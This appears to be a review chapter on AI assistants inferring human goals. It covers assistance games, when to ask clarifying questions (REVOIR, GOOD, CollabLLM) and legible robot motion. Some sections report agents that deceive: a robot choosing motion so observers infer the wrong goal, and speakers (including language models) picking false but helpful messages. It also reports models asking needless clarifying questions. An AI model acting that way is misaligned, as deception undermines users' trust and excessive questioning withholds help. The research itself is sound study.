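In an assistance game, a person has a reason to teach the agent her goal even if nobody asks her to, because an agent that understands it is more useful. Malik and colleagues found that this teaching emerges from the optimal solution without being built in. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a person who wants soup and a robot that believes she wants salad. She waits instead of adding spinach. A literal robot learns too little from this, but a pragmatic one reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach to remove any doubt, so she must want soup. With four possible recipes and β = 5, the pragmatic pair made the right meal 97% of the time, while a pair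 that ignored the effect of actions on beliefs managed 46%. When the person's choices were much noisier (β = 1), the figures were only 29% and 24%. The people were simulated and behaved exactly as the robot assumed.

Artificial agents can also learn to teach each other. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) gives an agent an extra reward when it can correctly infer the goal from its own actions. This made the agent's demonstrations less ambiguous, which matters most when there are few of them.

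### One round of reasoning

In Fisac and colleagues' solution, the person's best action depends on how the robot will interpret it, which depends in turn on how the person chooses. Finding a pair of strategies that fit each other is usually too slow to do during a task. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* identifies tasks in which a single round of this reasoning is enough. The agent imagines three players and then chooses its own action:

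1. A *solitary person* ignores the agent and chooses actions that would be best if she were working alone.
2. A *literal agent* uses Bayes' rule on the assumption that she is solitary, then picks a helpful action, with some random error.
3. A *teaching person* predicts how the literal agent would respond to each of her possible actions, and chooses the one with the best joint result.
4. The real agent, which is pragmatic, uses Bayes' rule on the assumption that she is teaching, and takes the best action given its new belief.

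The example is a building task with two possible shapes. One block already stands on top of another. The wide shape needs two more blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the next block and the agent places the last one.

Suppose she wants the wide shape, but a literal agent initially gives that only a 20% probability. She puts her block at the side. Someone acting alone would always do that if they wanted the wide shape, and half the time if they wanted the tall one, so the agent's belief in the wide shape rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 1/3. It still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it puts the last block on top. Putting her block on top would have confirmed the agent's mistake, so nothing she can do will get her the wide shape. For a starting belief b, the literal agent's belief after a block at the side can't exceed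 2b / (1 + b), however rational it assumes her to be, and this limit is below 1/2 whenever b is below 1/3.

A teaching person who wants the tall shape behaves differently. She could start with either block, but she starts with the one on top because it removes the literal agent's doubts and makes it more likely to finish correctly. With β = 1 for the literal agent, she expects a reward of 1.76 out of 2 from starting on top and 1.32 from starting at the side. If she wants the wide shape, starting at the side is better. Because she now starts differently for each goal, a pragmatic agent that sees a block at the side concludes that she wants the wide shape and completes it.

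The paper proves that this procedure is optimal for the whole task under two conditions. No two goals may share a best teaching action, and using these actions must not reduce the reward the pair could earn if the agent already knew the goal. The agent can check both conditions quickly, in time proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and agent actions.

However, the proof describes the limit in which both sides become perfectly rational. With the same starting belief of 20% and β = 2 for the person, the formulas raise the pragmatic agent's belief in the wide shape to only 42%, so it still builds the tall one. With β = 5, the belief reaches 71%. The difference also depends on assuming that the literal agent sometimes makes errors. If it never did, someone who wanted the tall shape would get it whichever block she placed first, and would have no reason to prefer the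 more informative one. Numerical experiments on this building task, without human participants, confirmed that the literal agent's belief stops at the ceiling, while the pragmatic agent's can approach certainty.

In AI safety, "corrigible" usually describes a system that doesn't resist being corrected or shut down. Here it means, more narrowly, that the person can convey any goal on the agent's list through her next action and get the agent to help with it, whatever the agent believed before. The literal agent is incorrigible when nothing she can do next would stop it from building the wrong shape. The result doesn't cover goals missing from the list, or whether the agent would accept being switched off.

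### When the person is not teaching

If the person isn't thinking about the agent at all, someone who wants the tall shape will start at the side half the time. The pragmatic agent will then be certain that she wants the wide one. Suppose 20% of people want the wide shape, the agent knows this, and nobody makes random mistakes. The four combinations then give these results:

| Person | Agent | Right shape built |
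|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Pragmatic | 100% |
| Teaching | Literal | 80% |
| Not teaching | Literal | 80% |
| Not teaching | Pragmatic | 60% |

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) proves that this order, with ties allowed, holds in every game where the person and the agent share a payoff. The proof goes down the table one step at a time. If the person is teaching, replacing the pragmatic agent with a literal one can't help, because the pragmatic agent is by definition her best partner. With a literal agent, teaching works at least as well as not teaching, again by definition. If the person isn't teaching, replacing the literal agent with a pragmatic one can't help, because the literal agent is her best partner. Wrongly assuming that someone is teaching is therefore never better, and often worse, than failing to notice that she is.

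Which agent to build depends on how many people teach, so the proof alone doesn't settle it. In the building example, the pragmatic agent does better on average if more than half of people teach. But when Milli and Dragan tested both agents on the data from Ho and colleagues' coloured tiles, the literal agent was at least as accurate even with people who had been asked to teach, although the difference was not statistically significant. The worst combination was again a pragmatic agent with people who were not teaching.

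One reason is that the pedagogic model was the better description of only 70% of the people asked to teach. When the researchers simulated that mix of people, the pragmatic agent's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal agent's hardly changed. But the pragmatic agent would still have been ahead, so real people must have departed from the model in other ways that reduced its accuracy more.

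A mixture of the literal and pedagogic models predicted people's actions far better than either alone, but an agent that used it was no better at inferring the rewards. Milli and Dragan show that a model can improve at predicting actions while getting worse at inferring goals. If only people who want tea take a particular route, seeing someone on it shows that they want tea, even if the model is badly wrong about how often such people take it. Correcting that error improves the model's predictions but not its inferences, which depend on accurately modelling the routes that people with different goals might take.

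*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* responds that a pragmatic agent gives the person more control over the outcome even when its model of her is wrong. The building example supports both sides. Among people who aren't teaching, switching from the literal to the pragmatic agent lowers the success rate from 80% to 60%. But those who want the wide shape now always get it, whereas before they never could. Those who want the tall one get it half the time instead of always, though they could get it every time by starting on top. As with the labelled buttons, the disagreement is partly about whether average accuracy matters more than leaving everyone a way to get what they want.

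The agent could also try to infer what kind of communicator the person is. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, asked 99 people to advise tourists who were picking mushrooms. An adviser could name a mushroom to pick, which helps right away, or describe what a feature such as spots is worth, which also helps later. The better choice depends on how many more patches the tourist will visit. A literal listener trained on the 2,772 pieces of advice scored 0.79 on later patches. Pragmatic listeners that assumed every adviser was planning for the same number of patches scored 0.83 and 0.91. A listener that inferred the number from the advice scored 0.94, slightly better than one that knew the true number, because the advisers didn't follow the theory exactly.

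These results are more favourable to pragmatic inference than Milli and Dragan's, since even a listener with a fixed and often wrong assumption did better than the literal one. But all the advisers were trying to help, so the listener only had to work out how far ahead they were planning, not whether they were teaching at all. A wrong assumption can still do harm. In a simulation in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), a listener that mistook advice about one patch for general advice did worse than a literal listener, while one that stayed uncertain about the speaker's intentions avoided this.

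People adjust to the speaker without being told to. Someone who hears "pick up the tall cup" normally looks sooner at a tall cup if there is also a short one, because the word "tall" suggests a contrast. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) reviews experiments in which this effect disappeared when listeners had reason to think the speaker had not chosen the word for a purpose.

Language models can be less confident about an unreliable speaker's instructions yet ask that speaker few or no extra questions. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested three models released in 2025 on instructions for stacking blocks, some of which left out a colour or number. One speaker left out only details that matched the previous stack, so the models could fill them in correctly from that stack. Doing the same for the other speaker was often wrong. After incomplete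 instructions from the unreliable speaker, confidence on a four-point scale was 0.6 points lower for GPT-5.1, 0.28 lower for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.1 lower for Claude Opus 4.5. But when the models could ask questions that each lost them a few points, GPT-5.1 asked almost none of either speaker, Gemini asked each speaker about 12 in 20 rounds, and Claude asked 8.5 of the reliable speaker and 9.5 of the unreliable one. People who asked any questions did so in 27.5% of rounds with the reliable speaker and 37.1% with the unreliable one, even though they never received an answer.

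## When is a clarifying question worth asking?

In the block-stacking test, the model lost a few points for each question it asked, so a question was worth asking only if the expected gain from the answer was larger. Decision theorists call this expected gain the *value of information*. An agent can estimate it before asking, from what it believes about the person's goal and from how good or bad each outcome would be.

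Suppose the agent at the drinks machine thinks there is a 0.7 probability that the visitor wants tea. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. Brewing tea straight away has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4. If the agent asks "Tea or coffee?" and she answers correctly, it brews the right drink every time, which is worth 1. Asking therefore adds 0.6, and the agent should ask if answering inconveniences her by less than that. If the probability is 0.95, brewing tea straight away is already worth 0.9, and the limit on inconvenience falls to 0.1.

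Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this calculation to agents built on language models. If b(θ) is the agent's belief in goal θ, and U(θ, a) is the value of action a to someone with that goal, then acting now is worth

V(b) = max_a Σ b(θ) · U(θ, a),

and asking question q adds

VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q) · V(b_y) − V(b),

where the sum runs over the possible answers y, and b_y is the belief after hearing y. The agent subtracts the cost of each question it might ask, and asks the best one if the result is above zero. Before costs, the value can't be negative for an agent that updates its belief correctly, because it could always ignore the answer.

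The value of a question depends on the stakes as well as the agent's doubt. If the wrong drink would make the visitor ill and counted as −9, the question would be worth 0.5 at a belief of 0.95, five times as much as before. Many agents ask whenever their confidence drops below a fixed threshold, so they treat the two cases alike. Dong and colleagues compared their method with such thresholds and other simple rules on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. Their method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

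An informative answer can also be useless. The agent could ask the visitor whether she is on a break or between meetings. If half of all visitors are on a break, her answer carries one bit of information, but it doesn't help the agent unless it is related to which drink she wants. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) builds a test around this difference between informative and useful answers. An agent has to make a plan without some facts that only the person it is helping knows. A solver calculates how much worse the plan could turn out without each fact, and some of the hidden facts make no difference.

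A question is worth less when the answer is unreliable. Suppose the visitor gives the wrong answer one time in five. If the agent's belief that she wants tea is 0.7, it should still do as she says, because it will then be right 80% of the time. But the question is worth only 0.2, instead of the 0.6 it would be worth if her answers were always right. At a belief of 0.95, the question is worth nothing, because even if she said "coffee", the agent would still put tea at 83% and brew it.

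### How REVOIR decides

REVOIR, the agent that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues introduced in September 2026, makes this calculation when goals, questions and answers are all in ordinary language. Its setting is a *conversational assistance game*, in which the state includes everything the two sides have said. The person opens with a request. The agent can then ask a question, which she answers, or act, either in the world or by giving her the information she wanted. In one version of the game, acting ends the conversation, while in the other she decides when to end it and can correct the agent first. Messages reduce the reward that the two sides share.

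In the question-answering tests, the person sets one limit on how many words she is willing to read in a message and another on how many she will write. A message within its limit has no penalty. Beyond that, the penalty rises linearly and reaches 1 at twice the limit, so a 75-word answer has a penalty of 0.5 if her limit is 50. This measure doesn't penalize a string of short questions, even though they might annoy her, but the experiments cap the number of questions.

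Before each reply, REVOIR works through four steps:

1. A language model proposes five possible intents and scores how well each fits the conversation. Rescaled to add up to one, the scores are the agent's belief.
2. The agent drafts an answer and scores it against each intent, which gives the value of acting now.
3. It drafts five questions. For each one, it predicts what a person with each intent would reply, updates its belief, and scores the answer it would then give.
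4. It subtracts the costs, and asks the best question if that is worth more than acting.

Acting without asking becomes more attractive if the person can correct mistakes. Suppose the visitor can exchange a wrong cup for the right drink, but the trouble lowers the value of the outcome from 1 to 0.8. Brewing tea at once then has an expected value of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94, so asking is better only if the question itself lowers the value by less than 0.06. REVOIR accounts for corrections in step 2, where it sets the probability of a correction to one minus the weight of its most likely guess.

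REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can fail to ask when it should. If the visitor's answers were right only 65% of the time, a single answer would not change what an agent with a belief of 0.7 would do, so REVOIR would give one question no value. But if her errors are independent, two "coffee" answers would raise the probability that she wants coffee to 60%, and the chance of getting both makes the pair of questions worth about 0.08.

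### What REVOIR achieved

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on questions with several valid readings, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several remakes. GPT-4o-mini played the user. It was given the intended reading, and it answered each clarifying question in one sentence or called it irrelevant. REVOIR predicted these replies with a different model and different prompts, so it did not have a perfect model of the user. A language model then graded the final answer from 0 to 1.

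With a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR's main advantage was that it asked fewer questions. At its tightest word limits, it scored 0.537 after an average of 1.9 questions. ReAct, a standard method in which the model reasons in writing before each step, scored 0.541 after 3.8 questions, and an agent that asked until its uncertainty was low enough scored 0.522 after 3.9. Scores had little room to improve, since answering immediately scored 0.495 and a model that only had to reword the correct answer scored 0.619. When the user could make corrections, REVOIR scored 0.564 with 2.2 questions and corrections combined, compared with 0.568 with 5.1 for ReAct and 0.541 with 11.9 for the agent using the uncertainty threshold. With two larger models, REVOIR also scored higher than ReAct when answering ended the conversation.

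More reasoning did not make the models better at deciding when to ask. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions above low reasoning effort. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did well without asking any, because it listed the actor from every version of the film. Listing every possible answer can replace a question, but the user has to read the whole list, and the grading did not penalize length.

The gains were larger in ADAPT, a simulated kitchen in which the agent cooks for someone with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food. These are the results for people the agents had not encountered before, all with the same underlying model:

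| Method | Preferences satisfied | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Reflection-DPO (trained to ask) | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, shown other people's preferences | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Told the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

The value calculation explains only part of this result, because an agent can choose good questions only if it starts with a reasonable belief about the person. The version of REVOIR in the table estimates the probability of each preference separately. Another version, which weighed complete sets of preferences and was given no examples, satisfied only 33% to 36% of preferences, no better than ReAct.

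Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also made the simulated user in the question-answering test reply "Just go with your best guess", or similar, a fifth of the time. REVOIR was still at least about as accurate as the best alternative. They then asked nine people to read finished conversations and say whether the last answer would have satisfied them. The readers agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases. But they accepted 10 of the 18 answers it had rejected, so real users might make fewer corrections than the simulated user did.

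### Goals that change during the conversation

REVOIR assumes that the person has one fixed intent. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. In its version of the assistance game, the person has a set of goals that can grow, shrink and change. Someone might begin with "buy cake ingredients", settle on a vanilla cake for 12, and rule out dairy only when the agent asks. The reward is the number of current goals that the agent satisfies.

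Exact inference is infeasible when a goal can be any sentence, so the method Goals from Open-ended Dialogue (GOOD) uses language models to approximate it. After each exchange, a model proposes new sets of goals and removes those that no longer fit. One version of GOOD then ranks the remaining sets by judging, in pairs, which is more likely given the conversation. A set's score is α / (α + β), where α is its points from wins and β its points from losses. The agent acts on sets that have high scores based on enough comparisons, and it can bring up doubtful ones in conversation. Because the goals are written in plain language, the person can read what the agent has inferred.

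Schmidt Sciences' *Humility by Design*, a profile of Hadfield-Menell, describes GOOD as an agent that asks questions and acts only once its uncertainty has fallen. In the actual method, a language model is given the ranked list and chooses whether to act or keep talking. Unlike REVOIR, GOOD has no step for weighing a question's value against the drawbacks of asking it.

Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and programming. Language models played the users and graded the results, and a small group of human graders ranked the methods in much the same order. In every domain, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat agents that worked from the full conversation or a summary, at a slightly higher cost. The better version was not the same in every domain, so this is a lenient standard.

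A separate test on 30 multiple-choice questions suggests that producing the right candidate is harder than ranking it. When the correct answer was among 20 candidates, comparing candidates in pairs found it every time, while asking a model directly for the most likely one found it about 60% of the time. When a model had to produce the candidates itself, comparing them in pairs succeeded only 33% of the time, about the same as the other methods.

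### Why language models guess

In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) removed information from real requests to a commercial assistant. When they removed both the task and its details, leaving something like "Help me work on this article", GPT-5.4 asked a question 10.8% of the time, compared with 8.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Code, a programming agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to clarify a vague request (13%) or get approval (11%). An agent might also seek approval for another reason, to leave the person more power over the outcome. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, but warns that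 some of its questions may be unnecessary or come at the wrong moment.

One likely reason chat models guess is the way companies train them. People compare possible replies to a conversation, and training makes the preferred kind of reply more likely. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that people who see only the next reply prefer a complete answer, even one that presumes too much, to a clarifying question. For the drinks machine, at a belief of 0.7 that the person wants tea, brewing tea scores 0.4 on average, while asking "Tea or coffee?" scores 0 because it produces no drink. Training on single replies therefore favours the guess whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If the score instead covers the whole exchange, the question earns 1 minus the penalty for asking, so training favours the question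 over this guess when the penalty is less than 0.6.

Zhang, Knox and Choi's solution is to score a clarifying question by the reply it leads to. A simulated user answers the question, the model replies again, and the score depends on whether that reply contains the answer the user wanted. If asking and answering directly do equally well, the direct answer is preferred, which discourages needless questions. Models trained this way scored 4 to 5 percentage points higher at matching answers to users' intended readings than models trained on single replies.

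### Rewarding the whole conversation

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) simulates several ways the conversation might continue over the next few turns after each possible reply, and rewards the reply with their average score. The score adds task success to a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was, and subtracts a penalty for length. In one example, a user wants code to split a text file into words. The untrained model also converts everything to lower case and deletes common words, which the user didn't ask for. That reply scores higher on immediate helpfulness, but a reply that first asks about the user's requirements scores higher over the whole conversation.

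In simulations, the trained model, CollabLLM, did 18.5% better at its tasks on average than the best untrained alternative. This was a relative gain for a small model, whose success rate on programming tasks rose from 11% to 13%. The stronger evidence comes from 201 people who wrote documents with one of three assistants. Those who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original model and spent 10.4% less time. They also spent 15.6% less time than people whose assistant was instructed to ask questions but not trained to. One person in that last group complained that the assistant kept asking the same questions.

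Training can also make a model ask too often. On a set of questions unlike those in its training, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

Zhang, Bao and colleagues reduced this problem with a method called DialogGRPO. Before training, they map out many possible conversations for each request. Each point on the map is the set of facts the user has revealed so far, and each question leads to another point. The method compares questions asked from the same point and credits each one for the facts it uncovers immediately and for how well the conversation tends to go afterwards. The trained model asked questions about 88% to 91% of the vague requests and only 5% of the complete ones. Without this training, the same model, when told to ask questions, did so for 38% to 47% of the vague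 requests and 43% of the complete ones.

These figures are based on the assumption that an agent should ask a question whenever a request is vague, regardless of how much effort the question would take or whether it would change the result. Under the value-of-information standard, some of those requests would not need a question.

How often a model asks is also a poor measure of how well it asks. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) examines a shopping assistant that has to work out which item the user means. Before training, the model asked questions in 52% of the conversations that needed none, but asked nothing in 74% of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions were offers to do something, such as add an item to the cart. Reinforcement learning fixed most of these problems, but in one training run the model stopped asking second questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026)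 finds that a model rewarded only for the information it gains asks useful questions but rarely, while one rewarded only for asking when a request is ambiguous asks frequent but less useful questions.

### Real people are harder to question

Nearly all of this research trains and tests agents with simulated users, who are easier to question than people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), agents completed 63.6% of customer service tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated users, who volunteered all the relevant information at the start and stayed patient when the agent made mistakes. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. The simulations were least realistic for speakers of Indian English and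 African American Vernacular English. An agent that relies on such a simulation to predict answers may therefore misjudge the value of a question more for some people than for others.

The burden a question places on the user is even less certain. Dong and colleagues choose a value for it by hand, and REVOIR measures it by counting words, but being interrupted during other work can be far more burdensome than reading a sentence. Answering some questions also means giving personal information that a user would rather keep private. Zhang, Bao and colleagues recommend that companies restrict what an assistant may ask for and give people a clear way to decline.

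People may also not know the answer yet. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *DiscoverLLM* that asking someone which tone they want for a piece of writing fails if they have never thought about it. Their answer may then be little better than random, which makes even a quick question useless. In the paper's training method, a simulated user can express only the preferences it has already discovered, and the model earns rewards for replies that help it discover more, for example by showing it something to react to. Training with this user improved performance on writing and drawing tasks by more than 10% and shortened conversations by up to 40%. In a study with 75 people, it also made conversations more satisfying and efficient. At the drinks machine, this would mean offering the visitor a sip of each drink before asking which one she wants.

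## How can an agent make its plans and knowledge clear to a person?

A sip of each drink helps the visitor find out what she wants, but she may also need information that only the agent has, such as what it is about to do or what it can see and she can't. The agent can convey this by how it moves, what it says and what it shows her. She is now the one drawing inferences from the agent's behavior, so to communicate well, the agent needs a model of how she will interpret each thing it could do.

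### Reaching for one of two cups

Suppose the drinks machine has a robot arm, with a cup of coffee in front of it on the left and a cup of tea on the right. If the visitor can tell early which cup the arm is reaching for, she has time to object. Reaching straight for the tea is most efficient, but at first it looks much like reaching straight for the coffee. If the arm swings out to the right first, it uses more effort but makes its target clear sooner.

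*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defines legible and predictable motion separately. A legible motion lets an observer infer the robot's goal quickly and confidently, while a predictable motion is the one an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Because the observer infers the goal from the motion in the first case and the motion from the goal in the second, improving one property can make the other worse.

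To score a motion, the robot assumes that the observer expects it to keep some cost low, such as the length of its path. Let V(q, G) be the lowest cost of reaching goal G from position q. After the hand has moved from its start s to q, the observer's belief is

P(G | s → q) ∝ P(G) · exp(V(s, G) − V(q, G)).

A goal therefore becomes more probable the more the movement has reduced the cost of reaching it. The legibility score averages the observer's belief in the true goal G* over the whole motion, with more weight on the early part:

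legibility = ∫ P(G* | motion up to t) · (T − t) dt / ∫ (T − t) dt,

where T is the duration. The predictability score is exp(−C), where C is the cost of the whole path, so the cheapest path is the most predictable.

In the two-cup case, suppose the remaining cost is proportional to the squared distance to the cup, and both cups are equally likely and equally far away. Moving forward then reduces both costs equally, so only sideways movement gives the visitor information. With suitable units, the odds in favour of the tea are e^(4x), where x is the share of the sideways distance to the tea that the hand has covered. If the arm reaches straight for the tea at a steady speed, her belief in tea is 73% after a quarter of the time and 88% at the halfway point, and the motion scores 0.75. If the arm swings right early enough to cover the whole sideways distance by halfway, her belief at those two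 points is 92% and 98%, and the score can rise to 0.88.

The robot finds a legible path by starting from the most predictable one and changing it little by little to raise its legibility score. The exaggeration comes from this process, not from a programmed rule. The robot has to swing wider when the cups are closer together. But if there are three cups in a row and it is reaching for the middle one, the straight path is already the most legible, because a swing to either side would suggest a different cup.

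In the two-cup model, a wider swing always scores higher, however absurd it looks, because the model assumes that the observer considers only the two cups. A real observer might decide that the robot is broken or doing something else. This is the missing-goal problem again, with a person as the observer. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, therefore limit how inefficient the path may become and maximize legibility within that limit.

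### Do observers read the motion correctly?

To test the theory, Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online and showed them videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human arm. Some viewers stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Correct guesses scored more the earlier they came, and wrong guesses scored zero. These viewers averaged 6.75 on the legible motions and 5.73 on the predictable ones, while guessing at random moments would have averaged 2.5. The difference was statistically significant but small, with the type of motion accounting for about 2% of the variation in scores.

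Other viewers knew the goal and rated how well the motion matched what they expected. The straight path scored higher for the dot and the human arm, but not for HERB. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach, each imagined a different path. One thought its hand was too big to avoid the other object, and another thought it would move one joint at a time. These five people had no shared idea of efficient motion, although the robot's model relied on a single one.

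A further experiment with 297 people tested how far a robot should exaggerate. As the researchers relaxed the limit on the path's cost, legibility improved and then levelled off. Many viewers of the most exaggerated path guessed correctly at the very start, so the timing measure did not capture what happened later. The researchers then showed 90 people only the first half of a motion. Those who saw the most exaggerated path were less confident and less often right than those who saw the moderate one, and were more likely to believe that the robot was heading for neither object.

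Later work moved from videos to shared tasks. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) tested legible and predictable motion with people working alongside a robot. Both kinds improved performance on the task, and people also reported more trust or comfort. These are separate results, since someone can feel comfortable with a robot and still guess its next move wrongly. The thesis also extends the method to gestures and to deception, where the robot chooses the motion that makes the observer infer the wrong goal. Other researchers have found that simple, straight motions can convey a goal as well as curved ones, depending on how humanlike the robot is. The evidence therefore better supports planning for what the observer will infer than favoring one shape of path, since the best shape depends on the observer and the robot.

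### Choosing what to say

The rational speech acts model scores a message by the probability that the listener then gives to the truth. An agent could instead score it by how well the listener then chooses. The two scores can favour different messages, as they do in another version of the mushroom-picking game, described in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (Liu, Sumers and colleagues, 2024). In this version, a guide advises a tourist. A mushroom's worth is the sum of a value for its colour (green 2, red 0, blue −2) and a value for its texture (spotted 1, plain 0, striped −1). The guide can name one feature and state a value for it, true or false.

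Suppose the tourist can pick a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a plain red one (0) or a striped blue one (−3). She believes the guide, assumes that every feature he doesn't mention is worth 0, and chooses in a Boltzmann-rational way with β = 3. These are the average values of what she picks:

| Message | True? | Average value of her pick |
|---|---|---|
| "Spots are worth 1" | Yes | 0.77 |
| "Spots are worth 2" | No | 0.99 |
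| "Red is worth 1" | No | 0.42 |
| "Red is worth 0" | Yes | −0.67 |
| "Green is worth 2" | Yes | −0.67 |

A guide who cares only about the listener's beliefs will never choose a false message, but has no preference among the three true ones, since each settles the value of one feature. Two of them don't help the listener choose. "Green is worth 2" is about a colour that none of the mushrooms has, and "Red is worth 0" matches what she already assumes, so she still picks at random. A guide who cares only about the listener's choice will say that spots are worth 2, which is false but makes her less likely to pick the wrong mushroom.

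The two aims can be combined in one score:

U = λ · (average value of her pick) + (1 − λ) · (1 if the message is true, −1 if it is false).

λ ranges from 0, where only truth counts, to 1, where only the outcome counts. In this example, the guide prefers the exaggeration about spots to the true value only if λ is above 0.90. If the guide had to choose between the two messages about red, it would choose the false one if λ were above 0.65, because the true one doesn't help at all.

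Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, ran two experiments with this kind of game. In the first, people's messages reflected both truthfulness and usefulness, and neither aim alone explained them. In the second, the two aims conflicted, and people traded them off by degrees instead of always putting the same one first. Linglib's *Signaling Bandits*, a software version of the model, lists the best-fitting values of λ. For people with no special instructions, λ was 0.55 when they could choose any of 30 messages and 0.75 when they chose between sending one particular message and staying silent. Encouraging people to be truthful lowered these values to 0.35 and 0.15, and encouraging them to be useful raised them to 0.85 and 0.90.

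Liu and colleagues gave language models the same kinds of choices. Asking the models to reason step by step made several of them more helpful but less truthful. GPT-4 Turbo, the most humanlike model tested, was stricter than people and rejected false statements, however useful, unless it was instructed to prioritize helpfulness. Developers have long since replaced all these models, but the experiment still shows that the wording of an instruction can shift the balance between helpfulness and truthfulness.

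The people in these experiments were willing to bend the truth to help someone with a single choice. But the tourist may still believe that spots are worth 2 when she meets other mushrooms. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* simulates this with nine coloured shapes, whose values work in the same way, and every possible choice among three of them. One simulated speaker considers only the choice that the listener faces now, and another considers all nine shapes at once. When each picks its best message without error, the results are:

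| Speaker's aim | True messages | Listener's average reward in the current choice | Listener's average reward over all choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs only | 100% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Good decision in the current choice | 49% | 1.67 | 0.71 |
| Good decisions across all nine shapes | 100% | – | 1.28 |

The speaker with the wider aim always says that green is worth 2, which is both true and useful in many choices. So an agent that doesn't know which decision a person will face may have a practical reason to be truthful, besides any rule against lying. But the simulation is weak evidence for this, because that message already gives the largest value in the game, so the speaker may have had little room to exaggerate. Also, when the speaker chose its messages less reliably, only 53% of them were true.

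Asking listeners how relevant a message was wouldn't reveal the problem with exaggeration. *Quantifying Epistemic Relevance* measures a message's relevance by how much it changes the listener's beliefs, whether or not the message is true. An agent that learned only from such judgments could be rewarded as much for a surprising falsehood as for a surprising fact.

### Changing the display to correct a belief

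A literally false signal can also make someone's beliefs more accurate. Suppose a pilot consistently perceives only two thirds of the tilt that a spacecraft's display shows. If the craft tilts by 10 degrees, she will think it is tilting by about 7 when the display shows 10, but she will correctly think it is tilting by 10 when the display shows 15.

Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020), in *Assisted Perception*, built an assistant that works this way. At each moment it does the following:

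1. It uses its own observations to form a belief b(s) about the state of the world.
2. For each display it could show, it predicts the belief b_H(s) that the user would form.
3. It shows the display that brings the user's belief closest to its own, by minimizing Σ b(s) · log [b(s) / b_H(s)].

The sum in step 3 is zero when the two beliefs match and grows as they diverge. If the assistant is certain of the true state, it minimizes the sum by choosing the display that leads the user to give that state the highest probability. The belief-minded guide uses the same score, but here the user may misread an accurate signal.

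The assistant doesn't need to know the user's current goal, because it aims to correct her beliefs and leaves the choice of action to her. But it does need to know her goals in practice tasks to learn its model of her perception. After each task, it asks her what she was trying to do and works out what someone with accurate beliefs would have done. It then searches for a pattern of misperception that would make her actual actions sensible. This reverses goal inference, because the assistant is given the goal and infers the beliefs. If she misreports the goal, or makes mistakes for reasons other than misperception, the model will be wrong.

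Twelve people tried the assistant on four tasks:

- *Reading a digit.* People saw a handwritten digit one row of pixels at a time. The assistant revealed the most informative rows first, and people recognized the digit much sooner than when the rows appeared from top to bottom. Compared with a random order, the gain was small, with 74.2% of answers correct instead of 71.7%.
- *Driving.* The video in a racing game kept freezing for a fraction of a second. The assistant filled the gaps with a predicted picture of the road, and people stayed on the road more. They also reported feeling more in control.
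- *Finding the way.* People had to work out where they were from messages about nearby objects, using a map that left out some of the objects. The assistant learned to mention only objects that were on the map and found in just one place, and people reached their destination faster.
- *Landing a spacecraft.* The assistant learned to exaggerate the tilt indicator by a different amount for each person. People kept the craft more level, and said that they found it easier to notice when it was tilting.

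In the landing game, everyone played without help first because the assistant had to learn from those rounds. Practice could explain part of the improvement, although performance jumped when the help began. Reddy and colleagues also couldn't measure what the participants believed, so they can't be sure that more accurate beliefs caused the better results. They could check this only with simulated users. In a simulated house, the assistant raised the share of users who reached their destination from 73% to 100%. The geometric mean of the probability these users assigned to their true position rose from about 0.18 to 0.49.

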